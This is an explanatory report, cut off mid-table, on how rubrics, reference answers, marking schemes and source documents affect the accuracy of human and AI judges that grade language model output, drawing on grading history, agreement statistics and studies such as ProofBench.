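# Rubrics and answer keys for people and AI systems that grade model work

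## What rubrics, answer keys and anchor papers are

A rubric is a written set of criteria, often with levels or points, for scoring a piece of work. Examiners use rubrics for work that has no single correct form, such as essays, proofs and the way a medical student examines a patient. They often add a reference answer, which is a correct or acceptable answer to compare with the work, or anchor papers, which are pieces of work with agreed scores that show what each score means. In the past few years AI developers have started using the same tools to grade what language models write. The evaluator may be a person or an AI judge, which is a language model that grades a model's output. Developers use the scores to compare and train models, so the quality of the grading affects how later models behave.

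### One answer, graded four ways

Suppose someone asks a language model why summers are warmer than winters, and it replies:

> The Earth's axis tilts by about 23 degrees. In June the northern half of the planet leans towards the Sun, so sunlight strikes it more steeply and the days last longer. That is why the whole world has its summer in June.

The first two sentences are right. The third is false, because the southern half has its winter in June.

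An evaluator with no guidance marks this answer by their own idea of a good answer. One might give it nine out of ten for its clear explanation, while another might give it four because of its last sentence. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) measured how much such personal standards differ. They deliberately left the grading uncontrolled and had 53 readers, among them English teachers, scientists, lawyers, editors and business executives, grade the same 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-grade scale. About 94% of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and every paper received at least five. The median correlation between two readers was .31, where 1 means their grades rose and fell together perfectly and 0 means they had no linear relation.

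A rubric narrows this freedom. A rubric that covers only one problem is a marking scheme. A marking scheme for the question about summer might give one point for naming the tilt, one for the steeper sunlight and one for the longer days. The model's answer gets all three points despite its false last sentence, because no line of the scheme concerns the southern half. A general rubric, which an examiner can reuse across many questions, might have a criterion for accuracy that describes weak, fair and strong work. That criterion covers the last sentence, but only an evaluator who already knows about southern winters can apply it correctly.

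(Usage differs here. Many educators reserve the word "rubric" for criteria with described levels of quality, and call a list of yes-or-no items a checklist. AI researchers call both of them rubrics.)

A reference answer gives the evaluator something to compare the work with. It might read, "Each half of the Earth leans towards the Sun for part of the year, and has summer while the other half has winter." Comparing the two answers makes the contradiction easy to see. The evaluator must still decide how many marks to deduct for it, and how to treat a good answer that takes another route. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), which uses rubrics to train models, distinguishes a rubric from a reference answer in that the rubric lists the content an answer should cover and leaves wording and order free. From here on, "key" means any guide made for one task, whether a reference answer, a marking scheme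 or both.

Anchor papers are earlier answers with agreed scores that an evaluator compares with a new answer. Given three answers scored two, five and eight, for example, the evaluator decides where the new one belongs among them. The psychologist Edward Thorndike made an early case for this method in *Notes on the Significance and Use of the Hillegas Scale*. He argued that a teacher who marks alone makes errors both in their private scale of merit and in comparing the paper with that scale. The Hillegas scale was a series of sample compositions whose values came from the pooled judgement of many experts. One unit on it was a difference in merit that 75 experts in 100 would rank correctly. Such a scale removes the errors that come from a private scale but not the errors in comparison, which Thorndike expected to stay large. He estimated that one careful judge in four would still place a composition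 worth 5.7 below 4.7, and another one in four would place it above 6.7.

Examiners often combine these tools. Scorers for the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education mark school essays using a rubric, scoring notes and student responses that serve as anchors. Testing organisations also call anchor papers "benchmarks", which can be confusing because in AI research a benchmark is a set of test tasks.

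### Scoring the parts or the whole

In analytic scoring the evaluator scores each criterion separately and then combines the scores by a rule. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that research practical questions and write reports, has a typical rule. An AI judge marks each criterion as pass or fail, and the score for a task is

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the weights of all criteria).

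If the tilt has a weight of 3, the steeper sunlight 2 and the longer days 1, the answer about summer scores 6/6, or 1.0. If the scheme also has a fourth criterion with a weight of 2, that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons, the same answer fails it and scores 6/8, or 0.75. The difference depends entirely on whether the scheme's writer thought of the Southern Hemisphere.

In holistic scoring the evaluator gives one score for the work as a whole, usually with a rubric or anchor papers at hand. An evaluator who knows the subject might give the answer three out of five because it has a good mechanism but a bad blunder at the end. *Guidelines for Constructed-Response and Other Performance Assessments* (Baldwin, Fowles and Livingston, 2005) describes an intermediate form called "core scoring", in which a response must show certain essential features to reach a critical score and earns extra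 points for others. AI evaluation has moved towards scoring ever smaller parts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, adapts three levels of detail from educational assessment: holistic, analytic and atomic. In an atomic rubric each criterion is a minimal yes-or-no statement, so the evaluator decides only whether something is present, not how much of it there is. Examiners have argued over the merits of scoring parts or wholes since at least the 1930s.

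### From examination halls to AI training

Most of these tools grew out of marking essays in bulk. Haswell and Elliot (2019) trace their history in *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*. At first, a single reader marked each essay and nobody checked the mark. By the first decades of the twentieth century, schools were comparing essays with graded samples or marking them with checklists. In 1940 R. K. Robertson, the chief examiner for the English county of Devon, had four teachers read each of about 2,500 pupils' essays quickly and independently, and averaged their scores. American examiners later added scoring guides, anchor essays and long training sessions, and stopped tolerating large disagreements between readers. Much of this effort was needed because there were so many essays to score. ETS, the American organisation that runs the GRE, a graduate admissions test, had more than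 1.3 million essay responses to score in 2012.

Medicine adopted the same tools after complaints about luck, because a student's result in a traditional clinical examination depended heavily on which patient and examiner the student got. Gleeson (2026), in *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins*, recounts that a 1974 critique of clinical examinations recommended checklists "to improve reliability", and that surgeons in Dundee ran the first OSCE in June 1977. More than 100 final-year students went through a circuit of 20 stations in one morning while examiners filled in checklists. *Evolutionary trends in radiology assessment* explains that the examiners in an OSCE agree on the questions, the answers and the distribution of marks beforehand. One examiner told Gleeson that using checklists was "intellectual boredom", and others felt that they had lost their freedom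 to judge. Many clinical examinations now pair the checklist with a holistic rating. According to *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, the checklist often fails to show why a student did badly, and the holistic rating is open to subjectivity and bias.

For AI output, rubrics now serve in benchmarks on a scale that few examination boards would attempt for a single test. The makers of *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do office work, engaged 71 professionals, and their records cover 32,274 criteria for 1,051 candidate tasks. The same kind of criteria can also train a model. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) presents a public benchmark of 75 prompts with 1,559 expert-written criteria, about 21 for each prompt, together with a training set of 1,000 prompts. In training, the rubric becomes a reward, a number that the training process pushes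 the model to increase. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for a response y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + w₂·s(c₂, x, y) + … + w_K·s(c_K, x, y),

where c₁ to c_K are the criteria, s is the score that the evaluator gives on each, and the w's are the weights. This is analytic scoring again, except that an examiner's slip costs one candidate a mark, while a slip repeated over thousands of training examples shapes the model.

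### Why evaluators can agree and all be wrong

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent scorings of the same work agree. Validity is how well the scores measure the quality they are meant to measure. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) ties validity to how the scores are used, so the same scores can support one conclusion about a candidate but not another.

If ten careful evaluators used the three-point marking scheme for the question about summer, all ten would probably award three out of three. Their scores would be perfectly reliable, but if the purpose was to find out whether the answer is true, all ten would be wrong, and adding evaluators with the same scheme would not help. Baldwin and colleagues warn of a similar problem in essay marking. A rule that the best essays must contain a certain number of examples is easy for scorers to follow, but it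 makes the test measure the number of examples instead of the quality of the writer's thinking.

AI judges make this mistake too. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) examines a study that set out to count the falsehoods AI agents asserted while working in teams. The study's AI judge counted any statement that conflicted with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's error. Three capable judges reproduced the error when the researchers scored their labels in the original way. The error came from the question the judges were given, so better judges could not fix it.

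In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more general test, noting that a thermometer stuck at one reading is perfectly consistent. They had seven AI judges decide whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the style, so the right verdict stayed the same. Others changed the substance, for instance from an effect in one river basin to an effect in all basins, and human annotators confirmed that these edits changed how far the claim overreached. With the judges set to a comparable level of consistency, their verdicts correctly stayed the same after 94.5% of the style edits but changed after only 31.9% of the substantive ones, a weakness that a developer checking only for consistency would have missed.

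*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) shows that some standard reliability statistics depend largely on which responses the judge happened to score, so they can be misleading about the judge's reliability. On the paper's set of responses, a scorer that made no errors would have received the same value as the AI judge.

### Measuring agreement and accuracy

The simplest measure of reliability is percent agreement, the share of cases on which two evaluators give the same verdict. It flatters evaluators who pass nearly everything, because they agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two raters each pass 70 of 100 answers and agree on 80 of them. If each had passed 70% at random, both would have passed an answer with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both would have failed it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so chance alone gives an agreement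 of 0.58. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. If each rater instead passes 90 of the 100 answers and they again agree on 80, chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to about −0.11. The raters agree as often as before, but only on passes, and they never fail the same answer.

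Plain kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. For ordered scales, researchers therefore use quadratic weighted kappa, which also corrects for chance but weights each disagreement by the square of its size. A one-level gap counts as 1, a two-level gap as 4 and a four-level gap as 16.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used this measure to compare AI judges with one another and with people. On a set of replies by AI assistants, the average quadratic weighted kappa was 0.66 between two AI judges but only 0.31 between an AI judge and the human scores. The judges agreed more with one another than with the human scores on all seven sets that used ordered scales. Part of the gap may come from noise in the human scores or from unwritten conventions that the human raters followed. But the judges also repeated one another's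 mistakes, which makes a second AI judge a weaker check than it appears. Where Jev, a cheap classifier in the comparison, was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

Kappa between two evaluators measures only reliability. To learn whether an evaluator finds real flaws, a researcher needs items whose flaws are already known, and a measure on which an evaluator can't score well by giving every item the same verdict. Balanced accuracy is one such measure. It is the average of the share of flawed items that the evaluator flags and the share of sound items that the evaluator leaves alone. If 10 of 100 answers are flawed, an evaluator who approves everything is right 90% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, which is chance level. An evaluator who flags 6 of the 10 flawed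 answers and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 sound ones is right only 87% of the time, but has a balanced accuracy of (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.75 and is plainly more useful.

### Knowledge and attention

The central question about keys is whether they improve the oversight of AI or make evaluators miss flaws that the key's author did not foresee. The example about summer shows how both could happen. An evaluator who has never thought about southern winters would pass the false last sentence, but the reference answer supplies the missing fact. If the same evaluator had the three-point marking scheme instead, they would have every reason to tick off the three points and move on, because a key also directs where the evaluator looks. The two effects are hardest to separate when evaluators could not check a model's work unaided, because they need the key most and are least able to notice what its author left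 out.

An answer key can help an evaluator catch the flaws it lists but make the evaluator miss others, and a single accuracy figure can hide this trade-off. Suppose an evaluator grades 20 flawed answers, ten with a flaw listed in the key and ten with an unlisted one. Without the key, the evaluator catches five of each kind. With the key, the evaluator catches nine of the listed flaws and one of the unlisted flaws. The total is ten both times, so an experiment that counted only the total would show no effect from the key.

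## Deciding what to show the evaluator

Whoever sets up a grading task has to decide what to show the evaluator besides the work: a reference answer, a marking scheme, both, or neither. If the work had to be faithful to a source, such as an article it summarises, the evaluator can see that too.

A source usually lets the evaluator check more of an answer than a key does. Suppose the person who asked why summers are warmer had also pasted in a page from a geography textbook. The evaluator could then check every sentence of the model's answer that the page covers, not only the points a key's author thought to include.

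### The work alone

Showing only the work takes the least effort, but it tends to make scores generous. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 AI judges on responses to 5,000 prompts, one response at a time and with no reference. The scores clustered near the top of the scale and changed when the same judge rated the same response again. A fluent answer looks good when the judge has nothing to compare it with. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) reached the conclusion in their title, *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, after experiments in three languages. They measured what each judge knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt included a reference answer and where it appeared.

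The evaluator's knowledge of the task seems to matter a good deal. According to *No Free Labels* (2025), judges without a reference answer agree with experts mainly on questions they can answer themselves.

### Reference, scheme or both

The most detailed comparison of the options comes from mathematics. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) built ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs written by three AI models for 145 problems from six competitions. Experts with competition experience scored each proof from 0 to 7, the usual olympiad scale. For each problem, they had a marking scheme that Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted from the reference solutions. The scheme for one 2025 problem gives two points for a certain use of the pigeonhole principle and at most three to a proof that stops there. The researchers told the experts to treat the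 scheme as a guide and to credit valid proofs that took another route. When more than one expert scored a proof, their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

Six AI judges then scored the same proofs under four conditions. The table gives each judge's mean error, the average distance in points between its score and the experts' score.

| AI judge | Proof alone | With reference | With scheme | With both |
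|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.680 | 1.330 | 1.069 | 0.964 |
| GPT-5 | 1.708 | 1.400 | 1.018 | 1.055 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.107 | 1.910 | 1.142 | 1.342 |
| o4-mini | 1.914 | 1.504 | 1.234 | 1.367 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.842 | 2.736 | 1.298 | 1.357 |
| GPT-4o | 3.001 | 2.371 | 1.827 | 2.197 |

Every judge's scores were closer to the experts' with any key than with none, and the scheme helped much more than the reference. This makes sense for these proofs, because a reference solution shows what a complete proof looks like but not how to score a partial one, and even the strongest of the three models scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems.

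Adding the reference to the scheme helped o3 but made the other five judges slightly or clearly worse. The drop was 0.04 points for GPT-5 and 0.06 for DeepSeek-R1, both well within the margin of error, and 0.13 to 0.37 for the other three. The extra document may distract weaker judges, but a simpler possible explanation is that the judges' instructions also changed. The prompt for the scheme alone told the judge to follow the scheme exactly, while the usual prompt for both documents called the scheme advisory.

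Ma and colleagues also gave three of the judges both the reference and the scheme, with strict instructions to follow the scheme, which allows a fairer comparison. The mean error was 1.095 for o3, 1.266 for o4-mini and 1.231 for Gemini, each a little worse than the same judge's result with the scheme alone. The reference therefore seems to add little once a judge has a good scheme drawn from it, and o3's apparent gain from having both under freer instructions probably came from those instructions.

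A key can improve a weak judge's scores and still leave them close to useless. On a seven-point scale, Llama-3.1-70B, an open model that Ma and colleagues tested separately, missed the experts' scores by 3.9 points with the proof alone and by about 3.2 with any of the keys.

### What the key corrected

Without a key, o3's main error was overscoring weak proofs. It gave proofs worth 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. It underscored strong proofs, giving them 0.8 points less than it did with the key. On one Putnam problem, o3 without a key called a proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7 points. With the key, it identified that a central inequality fails in some cases and gave the same proof 1 point. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which o3's scores with and without the key differed most, and found that 80% of them combined a sophisticated presentation with a fundamental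 error.

They also compared o3's grading with its ability to solve the problems. On problems where its own proofs had earned 2 points or fewer, o3 without a key over-scored by 1.4 points on average. This fits the idea that a key supplies knowledge the evaluator lacks. It isn't conclusive, because hard problems also tend to get bad proofs, and a judge that is uncertain for any reason and scores towards the middle of the scale will over-score them. These judges all date from 2024 and 2025, and a model that can reliably solve olympiad problems may gain less from a key.

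A more serious concern is that the experts had graded with the same schemes that the judges received. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 the reference and a freshly generated scheme instead, its error rose from 0.964 to 1.156, and with a scheme that o3 had written it rose to 1.196. Both errors were still below the 1.330 it had with the reference alone, but more than half of the scheme's advantage was gone. Much of the benefit therefore came from dividing the seven points the same way as the experts, rather than from detecting errors better. ProofBench also can't settle this report's central question, because if a scheme led the experts to overlook a flaw, a judge would look more accurate by overlooking it too.

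This seems to happen with o3 even when the experts catch the flaw. Ma and colleagues built their best grader by giving o3 both documents and taking a consensus of five runs, then read 50 proofs that it had badly misjudged. Some had earned high scores because their sections and lemmas mirrored the scheme, although the central claim was false. The grader was also sometimes too harsh, for instance penalizing the same mistake twice, as a missed checkpoint and as a deduction. Scores more than a point too high (10.8%) were about as common as scores more than a point too low (12.2%).

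### How strictly to apply the scheme

The same experiment compared three styles of instruction for a judge given both documents. The flexible style let the judge match a valid alternative step to the equivalent line of the scheme. The strict style required literal adherence, and the minimal style gave little guidance on how to use either document.

| AI judge | Flexible | Strict | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
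| o3 | 0.964 | 1.095 | 1.039 |
| o4-mini | 1.367 | 1.266 | 1.360 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.342 | 1.231 | 1.424 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the instructions should depend on how strong the judge is. They say a strong judge can tell when an unfamiliar argument achieves the same thing as a listed step, while a weaker one gives credit too freely unless the instructions tell it to stick to the steps as written.

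However, strict instructions made all three judges slightly worse at ranking each problem's proofs as the experts did. Gemini's rank correlation with the experts fell from 0.529 to 0.475. Gemini and o4-mini had been too generous, so lowering their scores across the board brought them closer to the experts' on average, but it didn't make the judges better at telling good proofs from bad. Someone who publishes the scores might accept that trade, but someone who uses the judge to pick the best of several proofs should not. The ranking figures are rough, though, because there were only three proofs per problem.

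### Showing the source

A good enough mathematician can find most errors in a proof by reading the proof alone. Reading a summary alone may not reveal its errors, because a false sentence can read as well as a true one.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case involving an AI assistant that answers from retrieved passages. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that it could not answer from the passages. An AI judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

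They asked three AI judges whether 1,100 claims had support in a document. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, not far above chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but did far worse without the document than the cheapest judge did with it.

Feedback from a judge that lacks this material can make answers worse. In one test, models revised their answers to prompts with requirements that a program could check. The first answers met 84% of the requirements. Some revisions followed complaints from a judge that had seen the answers but not the requirements. Those complaints led the models to break things that were already right, and the revised answers met 70%. Answers from models told only to revise met 87%.

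A source helps the judge only if it is the right one and the judge can use it. When Kumar and colleagues swapped the true source for another item's source, false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 when the judge had the true source. With long documents, the true source hardly helped, raising balanced accuracy on summaries only from 0.689 to 0.700. On translations out of English, the source lowered the share of errors the judge found by 7 to 11 points.

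Short extracts may avoid the problem of length. In a test on 166 answers, the three source sentences nearest each claim made up 11% of the source. A judge given only those sentences found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source, but made slightly more false complaints. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

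The same test measured the effect of giving the evaluator the source separately from the effect of giving it a statement of what counts as an error, which is roughly what a marking scheme supplies. The source accounted for all of the improvement in finding errors, and the statement did the most to reduce false complaints. An evaluator of this kind of work therefore benefits from having both.

### A reference beside the source

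Many developers already have a reference answer for each task, so they may want to show it to the evaluator alongside the source or in place of the source. Kumar and colleagues tried this with news summaries in which human annotators had labelled each sentence as correct or wrong. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked 632 sentences, about half of them wrong.

With the article, the judge correctly flagged 84% of the wrong sentences but also flagged 31% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.769. When it also had a human-written summary, it flagged 93% of the wrong sentences and 70% of the correct ones, and its balanced accuracy fell to 0.618. With only the summary, its balanced accuracy was 0.552, about the same as the 0.565 it had with neither the summary nor the article.

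The likely reason is that two good summaries of the same article can include different facts. Suppose an article reports that a town will build a bridge, that it will cost four million pounds and that it will open in May. The reference mentions the cost, and the summary under review mentions the date. The date is correct, but a judge that looks for it in the reference won't find it and may call it unsupported. Kumar and colleagues suspect that their judge relied on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article. They present this as an interpretation, since they measured only that the judge with both documents behaved more like the judge with the reference alone.

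The key helped the judge find more of the real errors, but it also led the judge to mark correct work as wrong. The failure in the example about summer was different, because there the marking scheme led evaluators to pass a false sentence.

The reference answer helped the judge on questions with a single correct answer. The judge graded one correct and one false answer to each of 500 questions. Its balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither document, 0.852 with the background knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer instead. Adding the reference to the background knowledge raised the score by 0.051. Part of this advantage arises because a correct answer to such a question repeats the reference, which makes it easy to pass. The share of false answers caught is a fairer comparison, and it was only slightly higher with the reference (88%) than with the background knowledge (85%).

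Showing the judge the question could also reduce its accuracy. Without either document, the judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.790 when it saw only the answer and 0.645 when it also saw the question, because it then rejected many more correct answers. It may have formed its own answer to the question and graded against that. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause is uncertain.

The result about summaries needs confirmation. It comes from one judge and one collection of news summaries, although two repeat runs gave nearly the same figures. A small language model decided which sentence each complaint referred to, and no person checked its decisions. The three researchers work for a company called Hosho. They wrote down two predictions about the reference before the relevant runs, and both were correct, which supports the result. But the record is in a private repository, so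 outsiders can't yet verify it.

### Why references helped in another open-ended test

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, reported more favourable results for references in open-ended work. They had 11 open models judge pairs of responses from five datasets and counted how often each model preferred the response that people had preferred. GPT-4o wrote the references for the main test. On average, the judges agreed with people 73.7% of the time without a reference and 79.1% with one. On the one dataset of summaries written to instructions, agreement rose from 71.0% to 74.5%.

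One reason these findings seem to conflict is that the two teams asked their judges for different things. Kumar and colleagues wanted a verdict on each sentence, while Shi and colleagues wanted a choice between two responses. If a reference makes a judge distrust everything it leaves out, the judge will wrongly flag many sentences. But if the judge distrusts both responses equally, its choice between them stays the same. Shi and colleagues even told their judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference, which may do little harm in a comparison but would be a bad instruction for checking whether a summary is true. The difference between judging sentences and comparing responses can't explain everything, since Shi and colleagues also report a gain when judges scored single responses, though those scores still measured general quality and not the truth of each sentence.

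The instructions also differed, and Shi and colleagues have direct evidence that this matters. In their own prompt, they told the judge to use the reference to check facts and as an example of a successful response. They also tried two older prompts that include a reference but little guidance on how to use it. With those prompts, the reference added only about two points on average. On the summaries, it added half a point with one prompt and nothing with the other.

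Weak judges gained the most from references. Agreement with people rose from 61.2% to 69.6% for Mistral-7B, a small model, but only from 85.6% to 85.9% for Llama-3.1-70B. One mid-sized judge did slightly worse with a reference. GPT-4o gained less than a point from references it wrote itself, as one would expect if references help mainly by supplying what the judge doesn't know.

Shi and colleagues then trained two small models, each on judgements it had made of its own responses. Both improved more when they judged with references. The benefit was large for coding and mathematics. For one of the models, it was smaller on creative tasks, where good responses vary most.

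Neither team tested the other's arrangement. A useful next experiment would give Kumar and colleagues' judge both the article and the reference, and tell it that the reference is one of many acceptable summaries and that it should use only the article to decide whether a sentence is false. If false accusations stayed near 70%, the problem would be the reference itself, and if they fell to about 30%, it would be mostly the instructions.

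### Choosing what to show

The evidence suggests that what to show the evaluator depends on how many different answers would be acceptable and whether the evaluator could do the task unaided.

| | Evaluator could solve it alone | Evaluator could not |
|---|---|---|
| One acceptable answer | A reference helps a little | A reference is essential |
| Several routes to a result that is right or wrong | A scheme, with freedom to credit other routes | A scheme, with orders to follow it closely |
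| Many acceptable answers | The source and a statement of what counts as an error | The same, with a reference only for comparing responses and with instructions on its use |

The first row has the strongest support, and it seems to hold for both people and AI judges. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, two of the researchers rated a model's answers using the official answer and the relevant legal documents. They didn't need special legal training, and their ratings agreed closely (kappa 0.88). An AI judge on the same task matched the human verdict 88.3% of the time. In nearly all of its mistakes, it rejected an answer the humans had accepted, often because the answer was right but less specific than the official one. So even with a single official answer, the evaluator needs to know how much detail to require. The reference also has to be correct, and *Judging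 Against the Reference* (2026) reports that scores become unreliable when the reference conflicts with what the AI judge would otherwise treat as correct.

The second row is based mainly on ProofBench. Its right-hand cell has a known drawback, because a judge given strict instructions may mark down a valid proof that the scheme's writer never considered. It would be sensible for such a judge to pass any proof that takes an unfamiliar approach to a stronger evaluator.

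The third row is the least certain because the result about summaries is narrow. If a developer does want a reference there, it is probably safer to have the judge check the facts against the source first, and show it the reference only afterwards, to compare overall quality.

Developers can find out where a task belongs before they write a key. They can have the evaluator try the task alone to see whether it can solve it, as Ma and colleagues in effect did when they compared o3's grading with its own proofs. They can also ask a few competent people to answer separately and see how much the results differ, which helps show how many answers are acceptable.

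They can also test the arrangement with work whose score they already know. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, gives three AI judges the case, a reference solution and an essay, although good essays on the same case can differ widely in wording. The judges also grade three controls for each case: the reference solution itself, the reference solution to another case, and a text that merely repeats the facts. A sound judge should score the first highly and the other two poorly. For open-ended work, a useful fourth control would be a good answer that looks nothing like the reference. If the judge marks it down, the reference is probably making the grading worse.

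## Writing and weighting the criteria

Before an evaluator can use a marking scheme or any other rubric, someone has to decide what earns points and how many. A sensible procedure, assembled from the practice of several recent rubric sets, goes like this:

1. State what the score is for. A rubric meant to rank models needs criteria that good models sometimes fail, and the guidelines in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) suggest that a model should fail about half of them. A rubric meant to decide whether an answer is fit to use needs every essential criterion, including those that nearly all models meet.
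2. Collect real outputs, which contain mistakes and good ideas that the writer would not have thought of. For *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, the developers started from documents that professionals in the same role had produced. A writer who has just read two answers may favour one of them without meaning to, so it is safer to draft from one batch of outputs and score another.
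3. Draft the criteria, beginning with what any good answer must do and then adding the mistakes that turned up in the outputs. For *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, experts wrote some general criteria from agreed standards and others specific to the facts of each case.
4. Make each criterion checkable on its own. It should test one thing and contain the answer, so "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" is better than "Mentions the capital city of Canada". It should not overlap with another criterion, or one mistake will cost the answer twice.
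5. Weight the criteria. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of legal and financial questions, had experts first choose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level's range.
6. Add penalties for serious mistakes. The drafting rules in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) require, for safety-critical decisions, an item that checks that a dangerous recommendation is absent.
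7. Try the rubric on new outputs, both good and bad. If a plainly bad answer scores well, the rubric isn't ready.

The fourth step causes the most trouble. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives an example of a bad criterion, which awards ten points if a summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed". An evaluator using it is close to having no rubric at all. *ExecRubrics* (2026) similarly cites older work on educational assessment to argue that vague criteria can lead raters to fall back on their overall impressions.

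But splitting everything into single facts can make a rubric very long. *FinProBench* doesn't do it because a complex financial task would need more than 1,000 items, and its rubrics have 38 to 49. Akyürek and colleagues do require each criterion to test one thing, yet one of their sample criteria, for a question about bank liquidity, awards ten points for stating all four steps in a list and none for stating three. That is right only if three steps wouldn't help the person who asked without the fourth.

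### A marking scheme for an olympiad problem

Ma and colleagues print their scheme for Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which shows how the parts of a scheme fit together. In the problem, P is a polynomial of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and P(0) ≠ 0. For some k smaller than n, every polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a non-real root.

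The reference solution supposes that all the roots are real and looks for a contradiction. It keeps only k + 1 of the roots, so that n = k + 1. Leaving out one root at a time then gives n polynomials of degree k, each with a zero coefficient somewhere. The zero can't be at either end, which leaves n − 2 places for it, so two of the n polynomials must have a zero in the same place. Let Q be the polynomial that remains when both of the roots concerned, −r₁ and −r₂, are left out, and let its coefficients be b₀, b₁ and so on. The shared zero means that, for some m,

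r₁b_m + b_(m−1) = 0 and r₂b_m + b_(m−1) = 0.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives (r₁ − r₂)b_m = 0. The roots differ, so b_m is zero, and then b_(m−1) is zero too. This contradicts the lemma that a polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients cannot have all its roots real and distinct.

The scheme turns this argument into four checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to n = k + 1 and set it up, or fully prove the case k = 1 | 1 |
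| Show that two of the polynomials have a zero in the same place | 2 |
| Deduce that Q has two consecutive zeros | 2 |
| Prove the lemma (1 point for a partial proof) | 2 |

It also caps the total, whatever the checkpoints add up to, at 6 if the proof does not justify the reduction, 5 if its proof of the lemma is flawed, and 3 if it stops at the shared zero. A proof loses one point for a minor gap, such as never using the fact that r₁ and r₂ differ. It gets no points for an unjustified "without loss of generality", merely stating a theorem, giving a few specific examples, or remarking that none of the roots is zero.

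A complete proof that never uses r₁ ≠ r₂ therefore scores 7 − 1 = 6. A proof that completes the first three checkpoints and partly proves the lemma is harder to grade. Its checkpoints add up to 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6, but the cap lowers the score to 5 if the examiner considers the proof of the lemma flawed and not just incomplete. The printed scheme doesn't define the difference, so two careful examiners could disagree. The other two caps change nothing if the examiner has added correctly, since a proof that stops at the shared zero has at most 3 points anyway. They still limit the score when an evaluator awards points too freely.

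Gemini had to follow fixed rules when drafting the schemes. The critical steps had to carry at least four of the seven points, and an evaluator could apply only the largest deduction. For a problem with several known solutions, Gemini had to write a separate chain of checkpoints for each and include an instruction to count only the highest-scoring one. A student who earns 3 points on one chain and 2 on another gets 3, because partial progress on two different proofs isn't equivalent to completing most of one.

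The scheme for this problem has only one chain, although it accepts two proofs of the lemma, one using Rolle's theorem and one using Descartes' rule of signs. The evaluator has to decide which steps of an entirely different proof are equivalent to steps in the scheme.

Two experts rated 36 of Gemini's draft schemes from 0 to 3, and both gave 35 of them a 2 or a 3. Their most serious complaint was that many schemes gave credit for merely stating a lemma or formula. They also noticed that the partial credit followed the steps of the reference solution. For one problem from another olympiad, the official human-written scheme instead based credit on how strong a bound the student had proved. Such criteria reward what a proof establishes, whatever its method, so they are fairer to approaches the writer did not foresee.

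### How the formula changes the score

After the evaluator checks each criterion, a formula turns the verdicts into a score. Suppose a rubric for the question about summer has four criteria: +5 for naming the Earth's tilt, +3 for the steeper sunlight, +2 for the longer days, and −4 for claiming that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. An answer names the tilt and the longer days but leaves out the steeper sunlight.

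One common-sense formula counts a penalty avoided as points earned:

score = (positive points earned + penalties avoided) / (total absolute weight) = (7 + 4)/14 = 11/14.

Another subtracts penalties from what the answer has earned, and divides by the positive points available:

score = (net points) / (positive points available) = 7/10.

| Answer | Counting penalties avoided | Net points |
|---|---|---|
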